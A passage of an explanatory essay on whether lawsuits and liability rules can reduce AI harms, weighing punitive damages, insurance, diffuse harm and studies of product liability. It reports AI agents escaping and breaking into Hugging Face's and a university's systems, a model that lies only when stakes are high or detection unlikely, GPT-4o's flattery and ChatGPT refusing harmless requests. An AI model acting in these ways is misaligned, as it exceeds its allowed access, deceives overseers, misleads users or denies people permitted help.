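American law is some way from allowing this. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in such a case. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the multiple in Weil's example is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement.

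The award also depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. If the jury believed 2%, the award would be $20 billion, and if it believed 0.02%, $200 million. There is no body of past disasters from which it could work out which is right. A court would struggle, for example, to say how likely OpenAI's escaped agents were to cause a catastrophe rather than a break-in at Hugging Face. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same guess, at least implicitly, and has to make it earlier, before anyone has seen how the system fails. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't help the jury estimate the probability.

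The proposal also depends on potential disasters producing near misses that lead to successful suits. In Weil's example, the $2 billion equals the entire expected harm, so the company bears the full risk only if every release like this one ends in a successful suit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could make up the difference by raising the award to $20 billion, but most companies could not pay that. Weil accepts that the approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

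Developers might also learn to prevent the harms that would warn of a disaster without preventing the disaster itself. A company that trains its system not to lie in clinical trials could end up with one that lies only when the stakes are higher or when it is less likely to be caught. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that liability could push companies this way. He proposes that courts give the most weight to harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would need expert evidence to identify those harms, and researchers do not agree on that either.

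Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. By his account, they worried that courts move too slowly for AI and that some developers would continue regardless of the legal risk. Weil replies that legislation could address both concerns by setting liability rules in advance and requiring developers to buy insurance in amounts that rise with their models' abilities. He was still proposing this combination in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

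Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay as soon as it released a dangerous system. But OpenAI, one of the largest buyers, can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. If the law required much more than insurers will sell, it would stop any developer that could not raise the money from its investors from releasing its system, whether or not the system was dangerous.

The nuclear industry met a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy a fixed amount of insurance, and the law caps their liability. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar layered federal scheme for AI so that businesses can insure themselves and adopt the technology. Weil opposes this because a liability cap has the same effect as a small W in the model. Victims might be more certain of some payment, but the company would have no financial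 reason to prevent harm above the cap.

### Slow, thin and untraceable harm

Most harm is far too small to bankrupt a developer, but the developer may still never pay for it, or may pay so late that the prospect of paying doesn't change its behavior.

Jean Bookout waited six years for her verdict against Toyota, and a delay that long reduces how much a developer would spend on care. A developer that discounts future costs by 10% a year values a $100 million payment due in six years at about $56 million today, and in the example it would spend $6.5 million on care instead of $9 million. A young company that discounts by 30% would value the payment at $21 million and spend about $3.6 million. If the court adds interest to the award, that offsets part of the reduction.

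Cars stay on the road long enough for a verdict to matter to their owners, but OpenAI sold GPT-4o for less than two years. A verdict six years after an accident would concern a model the company had retired years earlier, and the engineers who trained it might be working for a competitor. Weil points out that companies change their behaviour because they expect liability, not because of the award itself. But they cannot form a clear expectation while American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

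Companies can more easily escape liability for small losses spread over many people. Suppose a chatbot's wrong tax advice costs a million users $50 each, or $50 million in total. Nobody will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action could combine the claims, but arbitration clauses and courts' demands for proof of what each buyer saw block many such cases. Even then, a refund could not exceed what each user had paid for the chatbot. A state attorney general can still sue. For some thinly spread harms, such as the effect of political disinformation on an election, Weil accepts that the law offers no compensation.

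In other cases the loss is large but nobody can tell whose system caused it. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI-generated likenesses of its executives. The victim of such a fraud may never learn which software made the video. Suppose four companies' tools could have made it, and each is equally likely. The chance that any one company's tool made the video is 25%, below the usual "more likely than not" standard of proof, so none of the companies pays, even though one of their tools was used.

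Courts have occasionally let victims claim compensation without identifying which company made the product that harmed them. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, claim from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because nobody could tell which company had made each mother's pills. But those pills were all made to the same formula, while AI models differ, and a developer with strict safeguards would object to paying for harm caused by a developer without them. Developers that run their own models could search their logs for the conversation that produced a scam, but nobody keeps central logs for models that people download and run themselves.

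Even when everyone knows which system failed, several companies may share the blame. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, note that one business may develop a system, another build it into a product and a third sell it, under contracts that move the liability between them. CSIS finds that contracts with model developers typically limit a business customer's claims to 12 months of fees. The customer then bears most of the loss, though it cannot retrain the model. Trout thinks developers would probably escape liability for harm from many interacting agents, because no court could trace the cause.

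In a longer chain of causes that Weil describes, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. No court would hold Meta liable for the resulting accident, even if publishing the model made it more likely.

Confidential settlements weaken deterrence less than these problems do, because the company still pays. Character Technologies and Google had to consider what Sewell Setzer's death would cost them, whether or not the public learned the sum. But other families can't use the evidence, competitors don't learn how much was paid, and no appeal court decides the legal question. Each settlement therefore leaves the next plaintiff with a more expensive case and makes her less likely to sue.

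Victims who bought nothing can use product liability, as the Benavides family did, but it does much less for an organisation whose computers an escaped agent has entered, because the organisation mostly loses staff time. The Irreplaceable Education Fund lists an attempted break-in at the University of New Mexico's digital library and alleges that AI companies were investigating thousands of such events. Hacking statutes let some victims sue, but they generally require an intentional break-in, and a developer whose agent escaped can say it did not intend one.

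### What lawsuits do better than rules

A regulator that sets the level of care has to know how much safety each dollar buys. In the $100 million example, spending $9 million on care is best, for a total cost of $19 million. If the regulator mistakenly requires $4 million, the total rises to $24 million, and if it requires $20 million, to about $25 million. A court that applies strict liability needs to know only the size of the harm and who caused it, both of which it learns after the accident. The developer works out how much to spend on care from its own information, which it does not have to share.

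Making developers pay for harm matters most when nobody yet knows which precautions work. A rule can require companies to adopt an established practice, but Weil notes that no established practice makes very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for new methods, including ones that no official has thought of. Negligence law gives developers less reason to look, because they only have to do what a reasonable company would already do.

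Lawsuits also bring out information that companies would rather keep private. Independent engineers got access to Toyota's source code through litigation, after a government inquiry had ended. The threat of a suit can also lead companies to disclose information without a trial. Investors can sue companies that sell shares without disclosing an important risk, so Anthropic had good reason to publish its fears about uninsurable harm. State deception suits may lead companies to say less about safety, but under securities law, saying too little can also expose them to lawsuits.

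But a lawsuit produces this information only after someone has suffered harm, and judges often keep the most useful documents confidential. A regulator can demand test results before release if the law gives it the power.

Liability and regulation can make up for each other's weaknesses even when the regulator is unsure how much care to require. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in harm. Liability alone would lead a large company that can pay for the accident to spend $9 million on care, but a start-up with only $4 million to lose would spend $1 million. A rule requiring at least $4 million would quadruple the start-up's spending without changing the large company's. The rule would matter much more for a $10 billion disaster. A company with $100 million would still choose to spend $9 million, and only a requirement could bring it closer to the $99 million it would spend if it could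 pay for all the harm.

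## Have lawsuits made products safer in practice?

In theory, companies that expect to pay for harm take more care to prevent it. Economists have tested this prediction on small aircraft, cars, vaccines and medical devices, which have been the subject of lawsuits for decades. Nobody appears to have tested it on AI, though Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their chatbots since families began suing them.

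### Does product liability add anything?

Shavell, whose model underlies much of this theory, doubts that product liability is worth its cost for many products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, pointed out that a company already loses customers when its products hurt people, and that regulators already require many precautions. Lawsuits deserve credit only for the care they add to that. Polinsky and Shavell expected them to add little for widely sold products, which reporters and regulators watch closely. They relied mainly on studies of three industries in which lawsuits had multiplied:

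- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly in the two decades after strict liability arrived than in the two decades before.
- **Cars.** John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced every fix, though lawsuits may have hastened some of them.
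- **A childhood vaccine.** Suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Polinsky and Shavell weigh these small benefits against the cost of suing. For every dollar that reaches an injured person, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

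Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the studies make the wrong comparison. The studies measured the effect of moving from negligence to strict liability, but injured people could sue under both. No study showed how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that lawsuits alert reporters and regulators to dangers, so reputation and regulation would put less pressure on companies without them. They cited interviews from 1983 which found that liability influenced large companies' design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave no clear direction. They would keep product liability even without a measured drop in accidents, because they think a person wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account.

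In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) denied that they had proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They added that their critics had cited no study in which product liability reduced accidents.

Each side is right that the other's evidence is weak. The studies suggest that the extra liability of the 1970s and 1980s did little to make products safer, but they can't show that AI developers would be just as careful if nobody could sue them.

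Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning also supports liability more strongly for chatbots than for cars or drugs. Chatbots are widely sold and heavily reported on, but no American agency has to approve one before release, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had about 3,000 staff reviewing drugs when they wrote. They also accepted that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers can't punish it by buying elsewhere. Hugging Face was such a stranger when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

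### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

Manufacturers of small aircraft used to face suits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cutoff to study how owners and pilots behave when they lose the right to sue. A manufacturer can do little to improve a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people flying it.

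Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 small aircraft, out of about 210,000, from 1982 to 2003. After allowing for age, model and year of manufacture, they found that losing the right to sue cut the accident rate by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 a year per 1,000 planes. Planes that turned 18 after the law had passed showed nearly the same drop. When they reran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, they found no drop.

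Owners also retired planes sooner, and the hours flown at night, when crashes are more often fatal, fell by about two thirds from an already small number. The version published in 2012 puts the drop in accidents at about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

Part of the gain therefore came from people flying less, which has its own downside. The study also measures only users' care and holds the manufacturer's care fixed, so it cannot show whether the 1994 law made companies less careful with new planes.

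For AI, the finding matters most where the user controls the risk, as a lawyer does when she checks a chatbot's citations. It matters much less for a teenager in crisis, who is unlikely to be thinking about his right to sue. Chatbot developers, unlike the makers of old planes, also keep control of their products after sale, a kind of control the study does not cover.

Liability can also make people less safe by making new products expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000, and some people turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability may not explain the whole drop in sales, because a deep recession hit in the same years. Liability could similarly make AI users less safe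 if a cautious developer withdraws a service and its users move to a less careful competitor.

### Implants without materials

In the 1980s, makers of medical implants bought polymers and silicone from large chemical companies such as DuPont, for which implants were a tiny market. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product, and patients sued DuPont instead. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including heart valves and pacemakers.

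*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. US companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Material suppliers' own work on polymers did not decline.

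In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that going without the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the injuries some of those devices might have caused.

They warn that AI could follow the same pattern, because large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small firms that may go bankrupt if sued. A model developer worried about liability could refuse to supply companies that make medical or companion chatbots. Judge Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case as a possible component maker gives developers some reason to worry.

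But DuPont sold a raw material and did not design or test the implants, whereas a model developer can change the behaviour that hurts people. Exempting model developers, as Congress exempted suppliers, would remove legal pressure from the companies best able to fix the problem.

### Did sued companies make safer devices?

The strongest evidence that lawsuits make products safer comes from suits against the device manufacturers themselves. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass litigation over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to ask the FDA to approve a new device of that type. Its competitors' applications for the same type fell by about half as much. Applications for other kinds of device did not fall, and applications for the affected type recovered once the litigation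 ended, after seven years on average.

The devices companies introduced during and after the suits appear to have been safer. A smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death, and the total number of reports fell too. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device. Fewer reports could mean fewer users, or doctors may have stopped giving the devices to their sickest patients. Patents are a separate check, and during litigation a larger share of the companies' patents mentioned safety or the correction of faults.

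If AI developers responded to lawsuits as device makers did, they would release fewer products in the disputed area and do more safety work there, but safer products might take years to arrive.

The same study shows how much lawsuits depend on public records. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of medical device report some malfunctions and injuries to a database it did not publish. Reports made a lawsuit more likely only if they were in the public database. AI has no comprehensive public register of failures, and California's reporting law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers will therefore miss some dangerous systems, and companies will have less to fear from failures that stay private.

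### Did lemon laws improve cars?

There is little evidence on whether lemon laws led manufacturers to build better cars. In *Measuring the Cost to Consumers of Product Defects*, Smithson and Thomas (1988) studied what "lemon insurance" is worth to consumers, but a refund right can be valuable to buyers even if manufacturers change nothing.

Wisconsin required used-car sellers to disclose known defects, but Hoffer and Pratt, in *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules*, found that used cars sold there were not significantly better than those sold elsewhere. They also noted that economists disagree about whether the used-car market has the lemons problem Akerlof described. They studied a disclosure rule, which is weaker than a duty to buy the car back.

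It would be difficult to study whether lemon laws improved new cars. Other states adopted them within about a decade of Connecticut's in 1982, and manufacturers sell the same models across the country. If a company improved a gearbox because of Connecticut's law, buyers in states without a lemon law got the better gearbox too. Chatbots would be difficult to study too, since developers usually offer the same model in every state.

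### What changed at Character.AI and OpenAI

Both companies announced changes to their chatbots around the time of the first lawsuit over a user's death. The table lists later changes alongside the other pressures on the companies.

| Date | Pressure on the companies | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies, and newspapers report her son's death | Character.AI announces tighter content limits for minors, a clearer reminder that characters are not real people and a notice after an hour's use |
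| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says the same day that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that it will add parental controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC demands information from both companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls on 29 September |
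| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | OpenAI announces better handling of crises on 27 October. Two days later Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

The parental controls are the change most plausibly due to a lawsuit. The Raines had asked the court to order such controls, and OpenAI released them 34 days after the family sued. They let a parent set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. But three weeks before the suit, OpenAI had said that it was working on detecting distress and would prompt users to take breaks. The suit probably sped up work already under way, much as Graham concluded about some car safety fixes.

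The evidence that lawsuits led to Character.AI's ban is weaker. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Judge Conway let her case proceed, but only a day after senators introduced their bill. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers. It did not cite the lawsuits, though a company being sued has good reason not to credit its opponents. By its own count, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it lost fewer customers through the ban than a service for schoolchildren would have.

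The effects of these pressures may be impossible to separate, even in principle. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified in the Senate, so their lawsuits helped create the political pressure that followed. That supports Goldberg and Zipursky's point that lawsuits, press and regulation work together. Companies also make changes without lawsuits, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update four months before the Raines sued.

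### Has anyone measured less harm?

Nobody appears to have measured whether these changes reduced suicides, hospital admissions or any other injury. The available figures describe how chatbots respond to test conversations.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and chose hard cases, so these rates do not show how often real conversations go wrong.

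It also estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot responded badly to only 1% of them, that would still be 12,000 people a week.

Tests by outsiders were less encouraging. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. The test predated OpenAI's October update, and its prompts were not a sample of real use. A *Washington Post* columnist got around the new parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening another account.

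Researchers could do better by using Helland and Tabarrok's method. Character.AI's ban created a cutoff at age 18, so they could compare the health of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds who had used the app, before and after November 2025. The comparison would capture the effect of teenagers moving to other apps, but it would miss teenagers who had lied about their age. Researchers would also have to separate the ban's effect from that of OpenAI's parental controls, which began two months earlier and also stop at 18. The study would need usage records that the companies hold.

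Measuring how lawsuits affect frontier developers as a group would be harder still. Galasso and Luo could compare 45 companies across many kinds of device over 26 years. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they read the same news and can copy one another's safeguards, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. A developer that has never been sued may add safeguards because it saw what happened to OpenAI, and a comparison of sued and unsued companies would miss this deterrent effect.

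### Refusals, withdrawals and disclaimers

A company can also reduce its legal risk in ways that make its product less useful without making it much safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this made it less useful to many people who had no mental health problems, and said OpenAI would relax the limits. Some users had complained that ChatGPT switched them to a stricter model when they raised emotional subjects. OpenAI has not published how many harmless requests ChatGPT refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits did users more harm than good.

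Character.AI's ban removed a feature from every teenager on the service, including those who used it harmlessly. The ban may have been justified, because it is hard to make a companion chatbot safe for a child who depends on it. But teenagers could switch to other companion apps, some with fewer safeguards, and Character.AI's own figures would not show that.

Withdrawing a product is sometimes the best fix. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It did not cite the suits that blamed GPT-4o for users' deaths. Whatever the reason, ChatGPT users no longer received the model's flattering responses.

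The evidence on disclaimers is mixed. OpenAI's usage policies, as updated in October 2025, forbid people to use its services for tailored medical or legal advice without involving a licensed professional. The company said the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would keep answering such questions as before. The rule may help OpenAI blame users who are harmed by bad answers without making the answers any better.

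However, Sonali Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots included disclaimers in about 26% of their answers to medical questions in 2022 but in under 1% in 2025. The share would probably have risen if fear of lawsuits had been the main influence on developers in those years.
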